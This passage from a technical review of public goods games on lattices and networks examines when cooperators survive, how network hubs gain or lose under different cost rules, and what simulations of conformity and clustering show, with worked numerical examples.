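The likelier explanation is that counting all games reduces the largest payoff gaps against cooperators, measured per game. At r = 4, a lone cooperator scored only on its own game earns 1 less than its neighbours. When all five games count, it earns 2.6 less, or 0.52 per game. A lone defector's lead per game shrinks by the same proportion. Small or irregularly shaped groups of cooperators then lose members more slowly.

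Cooperators can also survive at a much lower r if players can stay out of the game. Szabó and Hauert added such "loners", who receive a fixed income of 1. Cooperators, defectors and loners then coexisted for r between 2 and 4.60. Loners displaced defectors wherever the defectors had driven out the cooperators they depended on, and cooperators then displaced the loners.

### Noise and the type of lattice

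In two-player games on the square lattice, cooperators do best with a moderate number of copying errors. Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators lost their advantage over a mixed population when errors became very rare or copying became almost random. On the triangular lattice, very rare errors don't remove this advantage, because two neighbouring cooperators who support a third also support each other.

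Neighbourhood games remove this difference, because any two neighbours of the same player meet in the game that player hosts. In these games, the r that cooperators needed to survive fell steadily as noise decreased on both lattices. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same pattern on the honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, and on random networks with four neighbours per player, neither of which has many triangles.

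The finding concerns the lowest r at which any cooperators survive, and less noise does not always increase their share of the population. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, measured this share on a square lattice at given values of r. As noise increased, the share could rise, fall, peak or dip, depending on r, on whether all players were equally likely to pass on their strategy, and on whether they updated simultaneously or one at a time.

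At very high noise, the benefit of clustering can disappear. Takiguchi and Nemoto show this for own-game scoring on an infinite random network with k neighbours per player. Near-random copying still produces patches, but a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours have, on average, the same number of cooperating neighbours. Their average payoffs therefore differ only by the cooperator's own payment and the return on it. This puts the threshold at r = k + 1, the group size, with no range in which the two types coexist. On finite networks, chance plays a larger part in this high-noise limit, and *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) derives an exact threshold for it on lattices.

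Group games remove the differences between lattices in how survival depends on noise, and Perc and colleagues conclude from this that the differences between lattices become "void". However, the amount of cooperation still differs between lattices. Flores and colleagues simulated seven lattices of 8,000 to 30,000 players each, at K = 0.1, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. They divided r by G to compare groups of different sizes.

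On two-dimensional lattices, cooperation at a given r/G generally rose with the number of neighbours. It was lowest on the honeycomb lattice and highest on a square lattice where diagonal players also count as neighbours, which makes groups of nine. Three- and four-dimensional lattices did not fit the trend, so the number of neighbours is not the whole explanation. Using the same K on every lattice also weakens the comparison, because players in more games have larger total payoffs, and errors therefore mattered somewhat less on the lattices with more neighbours.

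The square lattice and the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, allow a cleaner comparison because players on both have four neighbours and therefore take part in five games with five players each. But any two adjacent players on the kagome lattice share one neighbour, which gives it a clustering coefficient of 1/3, compared with zero for the square lattice. Cooperation was higher on the kagome lattice when players were scored only on their own game, but higher on the square lattice when all their games counted.

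The number of games that players share helps to explain the reversal. On the kagome lattice, a player shares three games with each of its four neighbours and one with each of eight players further away. On the square lattice, it shares two games with each of eight players and one with each of four others. Support therefore comes mainly from a few close players on the kagome lattice and from a wider circle on the square lattice.

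Flores and colleagues simulated a single group of cooperators surrounded by defectors, at r = 4 and with almost no noise, running 1,000 simulations for each starting size. Groups of up to three cooperators always died out on both the square and kagome lattices. Groups of four to six survived more often on the kagome lattice, and groups of seven to thirteen survived more often on the square lattice. Where cooperation survived, cooperators eventually made up about 54% of players on the square lattice and 22% on the kagome.

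Which lattice appears to favour cooperation more can depend on how many players cooperate at the start. When half the players initially cooperated, the square lattice contained enough large groups for cooperation to spread. When only 10% did, cooperators died out on the square lattice but could still survive on the kagome lattice.

Clustering also protects defectors. By the formula for lone defectors, a lone defector on the kagome lattice out-earns its neighbours until r reaches 12.5, compared with 8.33 on the square lattice, because it shares three games with each neighbour instead of two. This may partly explain why cooperation levels off lower on the kagome lattice.

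### Larger groups

Whether larger groups help cooperators depends on the measure. Hauert writes that cooperation becomes harder to promote as groups grow. But Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, compare values of r/G, the return on a player's own contribution, and report that large groups promote cooperation.

A straight border shows how both can be right. Let each player's group be a square of w × w players centred on it, so that G = w². A border cooperator and the defector facing it play in the same games, except for w games each. The cooperator's w extra games are deep on the cooperators' side, where everyone contributes, and the defector's are deep on the defectors' side, where nobody does. Each fully cooperative game pays r to every player, so the cooperator collects rw more from the pots than the defector. Its contributions total w², so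 it is ahead when r exceeds w, the square root of the group size.

| Group size G | Border cooperator ahead when r exceeds | The same value as r/G | Lone defector ahead of its four nearest neighbours until r reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 27 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 289 | 17 | 0.06 | 4,913 |

The required r rises more slowly than the group size G, so r/G falls. Larger groups also make it almost impossible for imitation to replace a lone defector. The defector shares nearly all its games with its nearest neighbours, so they suffer nearly all the losses it causes while also contributing in full.

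Szolnoki and Perc simulated groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice, adjusting the noise for group size. When all games counted, the r/G at which cooperators died out fell as groups grew, and it showed no sign of approaching the mixed-population threshold of r/G = 1 even in the largest groups. It fell most when players could copy only their four nearest neighbours, less when they could copy anyone in the group they hosted, and least when they could copy anyone in any of their groups. Cooperators thus benefit from playing with many people when neither side can copy the other.

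In simulations with groups of five at r/G = 0.74, where players could copy anyone in their own group, defectors advanced steadily until no cooperators remained. In groups of 301 at r/G = 0.24 (a synergy factor of about 72), cooperators at first overran most of the defectors. The few remaining defectors then earned so much from the large cooperative groups around them that others copied them, and defection spread through the whole population.

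## What a highly connected player stands to lose

On a lattice, every player can gain or lose the same amount, but on an uneven network, a player's possible gains and losses depend on how many games its position puts it in. A cooperating hub can therefore earn far more than other cooperators when those around it cooperate, and lose far more when they defect.

### The net sacrifice

A player's break-even point shows when cooperating costs it money, but not how much. Under cost per game, a cooperator with k neighbours lowers its own payoff, whatever the others do, by

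net sacrifice = c × [(k + 1) − r × Σ 1/G]

where the sum runs over all the games it plays in. Multiplying the averaged payoff in Wang and Su by the number of games leads to the same expression.

Take r = 3 and c = 1, and compare a hub with 20 neighbours to an ordinary player. Everyone except the hub has four neighbours. For each of the two players, no two neighbours are linked to each other or share any other neighbour.

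The hub plays in one game of 21 players and 20 games of five. It contributes 21 in total and gets back 3 × (1/21 + 20/5) = 12.14 from its own contributions, a net loss of 8.86. The ordinary player contributes 5 across five games of five players and gets back 3, a net loss of 2. If everyone cooperates, each player earns r − 1 = 2 per game, which comes to 42 for the hub and 10 for the ordinary player.

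| Everyone else | Hub cooperates | Hub defects | Ordinary player cooperates | Ordinary player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | −8.86 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Cooperates | 42 | 50.86 | 10 | 12 |

The hub's largest loss is 4.4 times the ordinary player's, and its gain from full cooperation is 4.2 times as large. Its temptation to defect is also 4.4 times as large, because defecting saves a player exactly its net sacrifice. Neither player can lose money if it defects.

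A high degree doesn't always mean a large sacrifice. If the hub's neighbours all have the same degree, the outcome for a hub that cooperates alone depends heavily on what that degree is:

| Degree of the hub's neighbours | Hub's payoff as the only cooperator, r = 3 | Hub breaks even at r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.14 | 2.09 |
| 2 | −0.86 | 3.13 |
| 4 | −8.86 | 5.19 |
| 9 | −14.86 | 10.26 |
| 20 | −18.00 | 21 |

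A hub among poorly connected players gets much of its money back because most of its games are small. If its neighbours have no other links, it profits from cooperating even when nobody else does. A hub among other hubs shares every pot with many players and loses most of what it pays. In all five cases, the hub would earn 42 if everyone cooperated.

### How much cooperation a hub needs

Suppose some of a player's direct neighbours cooperate and everyone further away defects. Each cooperating neighbour contributes to two of the player's games. These contributions return 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to the ordinary player but only 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74 to the hub, because 21 players share the pot in the hub's own game. The hub therefore needs 12 of its 20 neighbours to cooperate to break even, whereas the ordinary player needs two of its four.

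This comparison leaves out most of a hub's potential income. When everyone cooperates, the hub receives 14.86 from its 20 neighbours' contributions and 36 from those of the 60 players two links away. If every other player cooperates with the same probability, the hub breaks even on average when that probability is 17.4%, almost the same as the 16.7% at which the ordinary player breaks even.

Having many partners can even make a loss less likely. Suppose every other player cooperates independently with probability 25%. A cooperating hub then earns 3.86 on average and loses money about 6% of the time, while an ordinary cooperator earns 1 on average and loses money about 27% of the time. The hub receives contributions from up to 80 people, so a few defectors have little effect on its earnings, while the ordinary player depends on 16. When cooperators are rare, the same averaging makes the hub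 more likely to lose money than the ordinary player. If the probability is 10%, the hub loses money about 98% of the time and the ordinary player about 83%.

However, neighbours do not choose independently, because copying produces patches of defectors. A hub's neighbours may even all have copied the hub. Losses near the extreme of −8.86 are therefore more common than they would be if neighbours chose independently.

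### Splitting the cost

Under cost per player, the hub and the ordinary player each contribute a total of 1, which the hub divides among its 21 games and the ordinary player among five.

| | Hub, cost per game | Ordinary player, cost per game | Hub, cost per player | Ordinary player, cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this player cooperates | −8.86 | −2 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Everyone cooperates | 42 | 10 | 9.75 | 2 |
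| Cooperating neighbours needed to break even | 12 of 20 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 4 |

Splitting the cost almost removes the hub's extra risk. Its largest loss falls from 4.4 times the ordinary player's to 1.05 times. Its gain from full cooperation falls in absolute terms, but rises from 4.2 to 4.9 times the ordinary player's. The hub's spending no longer grows with its degree, but the hub still collects a share from every game. Each of its neighbours also contributes a fifth of a unit to each pot, compared with the hub's twenty-first.

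But this extra gain comes from other players. Under cost per game, each additional link adds two payments to the pots, which raises the population's total earnings by 4 at r = 3 if everyone cooperates. Under cost per player, everyone pays in 1 and the population gains 2 per person, however many links there are. The hub earns 7.75 more than the ordinary player because its 20 neighbours earn 1.89 each and the 60 players beyond them earn 1.91 each, instead of 2.

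On a more unequal network, some players can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose the hub's 20 neighbours have no other links and r is 1.2. If everyone cooperates under cost per player, the hub earns 6.15 and each neighbour loses 0.10. The neighbours profit only if r exceeds 1.33. Under cost per game, everyone profits from full cooperation whenever r exceeds 1.

McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, find the same kind of inequality in a related model, where a contribution benefits only the contributor's direct neighbours and not the contributor. In one version, a contributor pays a fixed cost and divides a fixed benefit equally among its neighbours, much as under cost per player. On a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, selection could favour contributing once the benefit exceeded 2.57 times the cost. At that ratio,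 75 of the scientists would be worse off if everyone contributed than if nobody did. The benefit had to reach 34 times the cost before everyone gained.

By contrast, when costs and benefits both grew with the number of neighbours, selection favoured contributors only if even the poorest player made a net gain. The rule that protects hubs from heavy losses can therefore leave poorly connected players with heavy losses instead.

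### Are hubs exploited?

Whether defectors exploit a cooperating hub more than other cooperators depends on the comparison. The figures below are for cost per game, with the hub or the ordinary player as the only cooperator:

| | Hub | Ordinary player |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | −8.86 | −2.00 |
| Payoff per game | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Total payoff of each defecting neighbour | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Distance behind a neighbour, accumulated payoffs | 9.60 | 3.20 |
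| Distance behind a neighbour, averaged payoffs | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The hub loses far more in total than the ordinary player because it meets defectors in more games. Per game, the two cooperators lose almost the same amount. Each of the hub's neighbours also profits less than a neighbour of the ordinary player, since one of the two games it shares with the hub has 21 players.

Evolution under pairwise comparison depends on the difference between neighbours' scores. With accumulated payoffs and a selection strength of 0.1, the hub has a 0.72 probability of copying a defecting neighbour it compares itself with, while the ordinary player's probability is 0.58. With averaged payoffs, the hub is slightly less likely than the ordinary player to give up cooperation.

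At a high enough synergy factor, a large degree becomes an advantage even for a lone cooperator. Pacheco (2009), in *evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, gives the condition for a cooperating hub to earn more than its defecting neighbours. If the hub's own game has Z players and each neighbour's game has G, the condition is

r > G/(1 − 2/Z)

The hub and any one neighbour share two games and receive equal amounts from those two pots. The hub also plays Z − 2 other games, each of which returns r/G of its payment. To earn more than the neighbour, the hub needs these returns to exceed the Z it pays in across all its games. The ordinary player earns more than its neighbours only when r exceeds 8.33, but the hub with 20 neighbours does so when r exceeds 5.53. The threshold approaches 5 as the hub gets larger.

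At r = 5, a lone cooperator is 2 behind its neighbours whether it is a hub or an ordinary player. Below 5, the hub is further behind than the ordinary player, and above 5 it is less far behind, or ahead. A hub that cooperates alone is therefore especially vulnerable when r is below 5, where the five-player games are real dilemmas.

*Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (2020) considers games in which the groups are specified directly instead of being neighbourhoods. It puts the survival threshold for a cooperating hub at the point where the hub's payoff equals the average payoff of its defecting neighbours. A defecting hub faces no such threshold, because its strategy has the local advantage at every synergy factor, at least until its neighbours copy it and leave it nobody to exploit.

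The update rule can also make a hub's losses irrelevant. Under death-birth updating on a star, where the hub is everyone else's only neighbour, the hub's payoff never influences who copies whom, even if it is deeply negative. Wang and Su point out that when an outer player is replaced, it always takes the hub's strategy. When the hub is replaced, only the outer players' payoffs count.

Entry fees can cancel a hub's advantage, since players in many games pay the most. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, payoffs rise with the number of contacts when fees are low, which makes hubs strong competitors whatever their neighbours do. High fees remove this advantage. In the worked example, any fee would also make it possible for a defecting hub to make a loss, which cannot happen without a fee.

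### When a cooperating hub gets ahead

A cooperating hub usually has some cooperating neighbours, so it matters how many it needs to earn more than its defecting neighbours. In a 2011 thesis, Pinheiro answers this for two-player public goods games, with one game on each link and payoffs accumulated across games. Contributing to such a game is a net loss whenever r is below 2.

Let the hub have k neighbours, of whom h cooperate. Compare it with a defecting neighbour that has m cooperating neighbours, including the hub. Under cost per game, the hub pays k, gets back kr/2 and receives hr/2 from others. The defector receives mr/2. The hub is therefore ahead if

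h > k × (2/r − 1) + m

When r is below 2, each additional neighbour raises the number of cooperators the hub needs. If cooperators split their cost, the condition becomes

h/d > (2/r − 1) + 1/k + (m − 1)/z

where d is the degree of the hub's neighbours and z that of the players beyond them. The hub's degree now appears only in the term 1/k, which shrinks as the hub gains neighbours. A larger degree makes it harder for a cooperating hub to get ahead under cost per game, and easier under cost per player.

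The same reversal occurs in neighbourhood games. The table gives the smallest number of cooperating neighbours the hub needs to earn more than a defecting neighbour, assuming that all the neighbours have degree 4 and everyone beyond them defects. It uses r = 1.5 for the two-player games and r = 3 for the neighbourhood games.

| Degree of the cooperator | Two-player games, cost per game | Two-player games, cost per player | Neighbourhood games, cost per game | Neighbourhood games, cost per player |
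|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 40 | 15 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| 100 | 35 | 2 | 70 | 4 |

Under cost per game, the number of cooperating neighbours a hub needs rises steeply with its degree, but the share it needs falls. In the neighbourhood games, a hub with 20 neighbours needs 85% of them to cooperate, and one with 100 needs 70%. Pinheiro's conclusion that more connections make things harder for a cooperating hub therefore holds when the number of cooperating neighbours is fixed, but a larger hub does better than a smaller one when cooperators make up the same share of every neighbourhood.

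This also reconciles Pinheiro's result with Pacheco's. Pacheco's formula shows that a larger lone hub can overtake its neighbours at a lower r. But if r is too low for that, each extra link to a defector increases the hub's deficit, and the hub needs more cooperators to offset it.

A rival hub is harder to overtake than an ordinary defector because it usually has more cooperators to exploit. In the two-player game at r = 1.5, suppose a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours faces a defecting hub that has ten cooperating neighbours, including the first hub. To overtake its rival, the cooperating hub needs 17 cooperating neighbours under cost per game, or 11 under cost per player if the other cooperators around both hubs have degree 4. Pinheiro concludes that cooperation spreads to poorly connected defectors before it spreads to defecting hubs. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation then helps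 the cooperating hub against its rival.

### The secondary dilemma

So far the number of links has been fixed. If players can choose it, unequal exposure becomes part of the decision. Pichler and Shapiro (2016), in *Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, study a model where players change both their strategies and their links. They treat strategy and connectivity as separate choices, each with its own dilemma. The first is whether to contribute or free-ride. The second, which they call the secondary dilemma, is how connected to be. Players profit from joining many games with many cooperators, but joining more games also means meeting more defectors who can exploit them.

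At r = 3 under cost per game, consider a player with four cooperating neighbours who can add a link to a fifth person. That person already has four neighbours of its own. The new link brings the player into the fifth person's game and the fifth person into the player's game:

| Player adding the link | New neighbour and its group all cooperate | New neighbour and its group all defect |
|---|---|---|
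| Cooperator | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Defector | +2.6 | −0.4 |

A cooperator who meets the second kind of group loses 0.5 in the new game, because it contributes 1 and gets back half. It loses another 0.5 in its own game, where six players now share what five contributed. A defector contributes nothing to the new game, so its only loss is the smaller share it gets from its own game.

If these are the only two possibilities, the link is worthwhile for a cooperator when the chance of finding cooperators exceeds one in three. For a defector, a chance of about 13% is enough. The secondary dilemma is therefore much more severe for cooperators, and defectors have more reason to seek new links among strangers.

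Cooperating neighbours reduce the possible loss from a new link. A cooperator with 20 of them loses 0.64 instead of 1 in the bad outcome, because one more person barely reduces each share of a pot already split among 21. A 24% chance of the good outcome is then enough to justify the link. A cooperator with many cooperating neighbours can therefore be less careful about its next link than a poorly connected one, although its total exposure is already larger.

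When r is below a player's break-even point, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. No number of links is best in every case, though, because the value of a link depends on who is at the other end. Choosing how many links to have is therefore closer to a gamble than to a strict dilemma, and a player with reliable information about potential neighbours could often avoid the conflict.

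Pichler and Shapiro use cost per game. They describe cost per player as only quantitatively different on uneven networks, though often more favourable to cooperation. For hubs, however, the choice between the two reverses the effect of an extra neighbour on the number of cooperators they need. In a fully cooperative population, new links only redistribute a fixed total payoff under cost per player, but under cost per game every link increases the total, so cooperators who avoid links out of caution forgo a collective gain.

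The secondary dilemma is about how many games to join. It is easy to confuse with the second-order free-rider problem, which arises when players can punish defectors at the expense of their own payoff. Punishment that deters free-riding benefits everyone in the group, so a player may contribute to the pot but leave the punishing to others. The secondary dilemma arises in Pichler and Shapiro's model even though nobody there can punish anyone.

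## When hubs spread cooperation and when they do not

A hub that earns more than its neighbours has little reason to copy them, while all of them may copy the hub. This is true of cooperating and defecting hubs alike, so a hub can initially spread either strategy. The two kinds of hub begin to differ only after their neighbours have started to copy them.

### The feedback step by step

In the earlier example, the hub has 20 neighbours of degree four and 60 players two links away, with r = 3 under cost per game. Suppose half of all the other players cooperate, scattered at random. A cooperating hub then earns 16.6 on average, compared with 6.6 for each defecting neighbour. A defecting hub earns 25.4, compared with 3.4 for each cooperating neighbour. In both cases the hub earns much more than the players around it, and at this point a defecting hub earns more than a cooperating one.

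Now the neighbours copy the hub, and later the players beyond them do the same:

| Stage | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all other players cooperate | 16.6 | 25.4 |
| All 20 neighbours have the hub's strategy, half of those beyond cooperate | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Everyone has the hub's strategy | 42.0 | 0 |

A hub's income rises by 0.74 for each neighbour who takes up cooperation and falls by 0.74 for each who gives it up. The cooperating hub earns more than the defecting hub once 16 of the 20 neighbours around each hub share that hub's strategy. Under cost per player, 12 are enough. Pacheco describes defectors as "victims of their own success", because a defector loses its source of income when others copy it.

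A defecting hub that has lost its income readily switches to cooperation, but only if it has a prosperous cooperator among its neighbours. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, find the same order of events in two-player games as Pinheiro's thesis. The cooperating hub first converts the poorly connected players around it. Their contributions raise its income while the defecting hub's income falls. Once the cooperating hub earns more, the defecting hub copies it, and the defecting hub's neighbours follow.

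In Pacheco's account of simulations of neighbourhood games, the most highly connected players are the quickest to become cooperators. This is compatible with the order described above, in which a particular hub's neighbours switch before a rival hub does. Hubs as a class can still finish early because there are few of them and they are often linked to each other, while many poorly connected players have to wait until a nearby defecting hub starts cooperating.

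The process needs at least one cooperating hub at the start. If half the players cooperate at random, the chance that the ten largest hubs all defect is only about one in a thousand, so this starting point favours cooperation. To examine how much depends on the initial number of cooperators, Pacheco and colleagues calculated whether cooperators would tend to gain or lose ground at each share of the population. They used two-player games on scale-free networks of 500 players and assumed that every player had at least one neighbour with the same strategy. Under cost per game, cooperators lost ground below a critical share and gained above it. Under cost per player, the critical share was below 0.6%, or three players, at both r = 1.25 and r = 1.5.

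Hubs thus turn a game in which defection always wins into one where the outcome depends on the starting point. They do this by changing whom players copy. Each player would still earn more by defecting, whatever the others did.

### The 2008 simulations

Santos, Santos and Pacheco tested this mechanism in neighbourhood games in 2008. According to Pacheco's slides, they simulated 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours, on either a regular network or a scale-free one. Half the players cooperated at the start. Each simulation ran for a million generations, and they did many runs on each of many networks of both types.

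In every generation, each player compared its accumulated payoff with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by M, the largest difference possible. Otherwise the player kept its own strategy. A hub therefore kept its strategy as long as it earned at least as much as each of its neighbours.

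The researchers reported their results as r divided by the average group size, which is five on both types of network. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperation on scale-free networks under cost per player became viable at a ratio of 0.3, or r = 1.5. Cooperators on lattices needed more than twice that value, so their threshold must have been above r = 3. On uneven networks, cooperators took over the whole population at values of r too low for any cooperators to survive on regular networks.

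Uneven networks helped cooperation much less under cost per game. Perc and colleagues write that heterogeneity promotes cooperation significantly only when cooperators split their cost, and they attribute the effect to unequal contributions. In each game, a cooperator earns less than the defectors by the amount it contributes. Under cost per player, a hub splits its contribution across many games, so it falls only slightly behind in each.

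Unequal contributions do not always help cooperation. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) gave cooperators on a square lattice different contributions, which players copied along with the strategy. They scored players only on the game they hosted. Cooperation did best when everyone contributed 0.4. When initial contributions ranged from 0.4 to 5, fewer cooperators survived at values of r between about 4.4 and 5, because high contributors displaced some of the low ones. On a lattice, a player's contribution is unrelated to the number of games it plays. The 2008 result depends on the players who contribute least to each game also collecting from the most games.

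At r = 1.5, small groups cannot explain cooperation either, because a player gets back only half of its contribution even in the scale-free network's many three-player games. Cooperators must therefore have spread through copying.

### Longer runs in 2026

Manfredi and colleagues repeated the simulations under cost per game, with the same population size, average degree and copying rule. They made 300 runs per setting, 30 on each of ten networks. Each run lasted up to ten million generations but could stop early if the level of cooperation had settled or one strategy had taken over.

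Cooperators died out at r = 2 on both the scale-free network and the ring. At r = 3, they averaged 70.3% of players on the scale-free network and 69.5% on the ring. Manfredi and colleagues conclude that the advantage reported in 2008 tends to disappear in longer simulations.

The averages at r = 3 hide very different outcomes. Judging by the average and spread of the scale-free results, about 70% of runs ended with nearly everyone cooperating and about 30% with everyone defecting. This split fits the feedback, since early chance events can decide which strategy the main hubs adopt. When outcomes vary this much, a difference of 0.8 percentage points between two networks is too small to be meaningful.

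Manfredi and colleagues tried only whole-number values of r, so they could place both networks' thresholds only between 2 and 3, and the scale-free network's could still be lower. The scale-free network also had a small advantage at r = 4 and r = 5, because cooperators took it over completely while a few defectors always survived on the ring.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that hubs help cooperation under cost per game. At r = 3, a player who contributes to one of the scale-free network's many three-player games gets the full contribution back, whereas every game on the ring is a dilemma. The scale-free network thus had an advantage unrelated to hubs, yet cooperation there was no higher than on the ring.

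The larger effect under cost per player probably survives this correction. Splitting the cost on a ring divides every payoff by five, including M, so it leaves every copying probability unchanged. The 2026 results for the ring therefore apply to both cost rules. Even long runs on the ring produced no cooperation at r = 2, whereas cooperators were present on scale-free networks at r = 1.5 in the 2008 simulations. But the gap is probably smaller than the factor of two reported in 2008, because cooperators on the ring can survive at r = 3 if the simulation runs long enough. Manfredi and colleagues did not simulate cost per player, so this is an inference.

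### When players follow the majority

The main purpose of the 2026 simulations was to study conformity. Each player had a fixed weight α between 0 and 1 that determined how much it cared about payoffs. After choosing a random neighbour, it copied that neighbour's strategy with probability

α × (payoff difference / M, if the neighbour earned more) + (1 − α) × (share of the player's own group with the neighbour's strategy)

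The group here is the player and all its neighbours. Suppose a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours earns more than any of them, but 15 of them defect. If only payoffs matter, the hub never switches. With α = 0.5, it has a 75% chance of choosing a defector and then copies that defector with probability 0.5 × 15/21. This gives it a 27% chance of switching in every generation, however much it earns.

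Manfredi and colleagues drew the weights at random from three distributions, with average values of α of about 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09. The table shows the average share of cooperators on the scale-free network:

| r | Payoffs only | Weak conformity (average α 0.91) | Moderate conformity (0.5) | Strong conformity (0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 70.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% | 42.7% |
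| 4 | 100% | 100% | 71.4% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 54.0% |

With any conformity, every run on this network ended with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so the percentages are also the chances that cooperators took over. Moderate conformity more than halved that chance at r = 3. Under strong conformity, payoffs had so little influence that cooperators took over in only slightly more than half of runs, even at r = 5. The weak influence of payoffs also explains why cooperators sometimes won at r = 2, where players who compared only payoffs always ended up defecting.

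On the ring, conformity had the opposite effect. As conformity became stronger, average cooperation at r = 3 rose from 69.5% to 81.4%, then 86.9% and finally 100%, and at r = 4 and r = 5 the last defectors disappeared. A lone defector on the ring is protected because it earns more than its neighbours, but conformity removes that protection because the defector is in the minority. A cooperating hub loses its protection in the same way if most of its neighbours defect.

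According to Manfredi and colleagues, studies of two-player games offer two ways to reduce the damage on uneven networks. Players can compare payoffs adjusted for degree, or they can conform less the more neighbours they have, which leaves hubs freer to keep a strategy that their neighbours have not yet adopted.

### Do hubs matter only because payoffs add up?

The main objection to the hub mechanism is that it depends on the choice of scoring rule. A hub earns more mainly because it plays more games, so much of its influence would disappear if players compared average earnings per game rather than total earnings.

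The starting point of the worked example, with half the other players cooperating, shows how much depends on this:

| Player | Accumulated payoff | Averaged payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 16.6 | 0.79 |
| Its defecting neighbour | 6.6 | 1.32 |
| Defecting hub | 25.4 | 1.21 |
| Its cooperating neighbour | 3.4 | 0.68 |

Each hub has a higher payoff than its neighbours when payoffs are accumulated, but when they are averaged, the defector's payoff is 0.53 higher in both pairs, whether or not it is the hub. The cooperating hub then tends to copy its neighbours, and the feedback that would have raised its payoff never starts. Cooperators could still support one another in patches, as they do on lattices, but the hub's position would help them little.

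Simulations of two-player games support this. *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) reports that scoring players on normalised payoffs can eliminate the advantage of scale-free networks. Making poorly connected players less likely to pass on their strategies could restore cooperation under the same scoring. Hubs then regained their influence without earning more per game. This suggests that hubs support cooperation when many players copy them, and that accumulated payoffs are one way to bring that about.

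For neighbourhood games, the evidence on scoring is less direct. Perc and colleagues describe simulations on scale-free networks in which cooperation fell when better-connected cooperators contributed more. It rose when poorly connected cooperators contributed most or when hubs received the largest share of each pot. In other simulations, players were more likely to imitate well-connected neighbours, and cooperation was highest when this likelihood rose in proportion to degree. These results fit the view that hubs help cooperation when they earn high payoffs or have influence, but none of the simulations tested averaged payoffs.

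Fees for taking part, which fall most heavily on hubs, can also remove the advantage that uneven networks give cooperation. Masuda found that even a fairly small fee did this in two-player games among 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours.

In neighbourhood games, fees can even favour defecting hubs over cooperating ones. In the worked example, the hub plays 16 more games than each of its neighbours, so a fee of 1 per game would reduce its lead by 16. At the starting point, a cooperating hub loses its lead over a defecting neighbour when the fee exceeds 0.62, while a defecting hub stays ahead of a cooperating neighbour until the fee reaches 1.38. Between these values, neighbours would imitate only defecting hubs. The average player earns 1 per game before fees at this stage, so even a fee below average earnings can have this effect.

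Fees do much less harm once cooperation is established. If everyone cooperates except one of the hub's neighbours, the hub still earns more than that defector up to a fee of 1.8. A moderate fee could therefore prevent cooperation from spreading in a mixed population without destroying it in a cooperative one.

Another assumption is that players copy successful neighbours. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* considers a different game, in which people who receive help may pass it on to someone else. Its model of players who change strategy only if they themselves would gain produced less cooperation on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone had similar numbers of neighbours. In a neighbourhood game, such players would cooperate only when r exceeded their own break-even point, and a rich cooperating hub would not influence them.

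### Links between hubs

A cooperating hub can convert a defecting hub directly only if the two are neighbours. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review mainly of two-player games, attributes the high level of cooperation on scale-free networks to links between hubs. When researchers removed these links, cooperation collapsed.

In neighbourhood games, however, too many links between hubs harm cooperation. Perc and colleagues report that scale-free networks were worse for cooperation when players mostly had neighbours of similar degree, and that cooperation began at a lower r when well-connected players mostly had poorly connected neighbours. Battiston and colleagues likewise note that a tendency for hubs to link to each other can cancel the benefit of a scale-free network.

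This may be because a hub surrounded by other hubs loses most of what it contributes, since all its games are large. Its neighbours also play as many games as it does, so it no longer earns much more than they do. Such a cluster resembles a regular network with very large groups.

These findings can be reconciled if a few links between hubs are enough for cooperation to spread between them, while most of a hub's links need to go to players with few neighbours. No single experiment establishes this, because the studies changed the networks in different ways and used different games.

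The number of links in the whole network also affects cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues simulated two-player games among 1,000 players on scale-free networks at r = 1.8. Under cost per game, cooperation could hardly survive when the average degree exceeded ten. Under cost per player, it survived at average degrees roughly four times as high. Networks with less variation in degree than scale-free networks gave intermediate results. Since real social networks often have high average degrees, cooperation that depends on hubs under cost per game may be limited to sparse networks.

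### Triangles around a hub

Triangles matter in neighbourhood games because when two of a hub's neighbours are linked, each contributes to the other's game, and the hub takes a share from both games. Rong, Yang and Wang (2010) compared hubs with and without such triangles in *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks*.

Let the hub have k₀ neighbours, each of degree k₁, and let n of them cooperate. Everyone further away defects, and cooperators split a cost of 1 among their games. Without triangles, the hub's lead over a defecting neighbour is

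r/(k₁ + 1) × [(k₀ − 1)/(k₀ + 1) + n/(k₁ + 1)] − 1

The first term in the square brackets comes from the hub's contributions to games the defector does not play in. The second comes from games hosted by cooperating neighbours.

Now suppose the hub's neighbours form linked pairs, and the defector's partner cooperates. The hub's lead becomes

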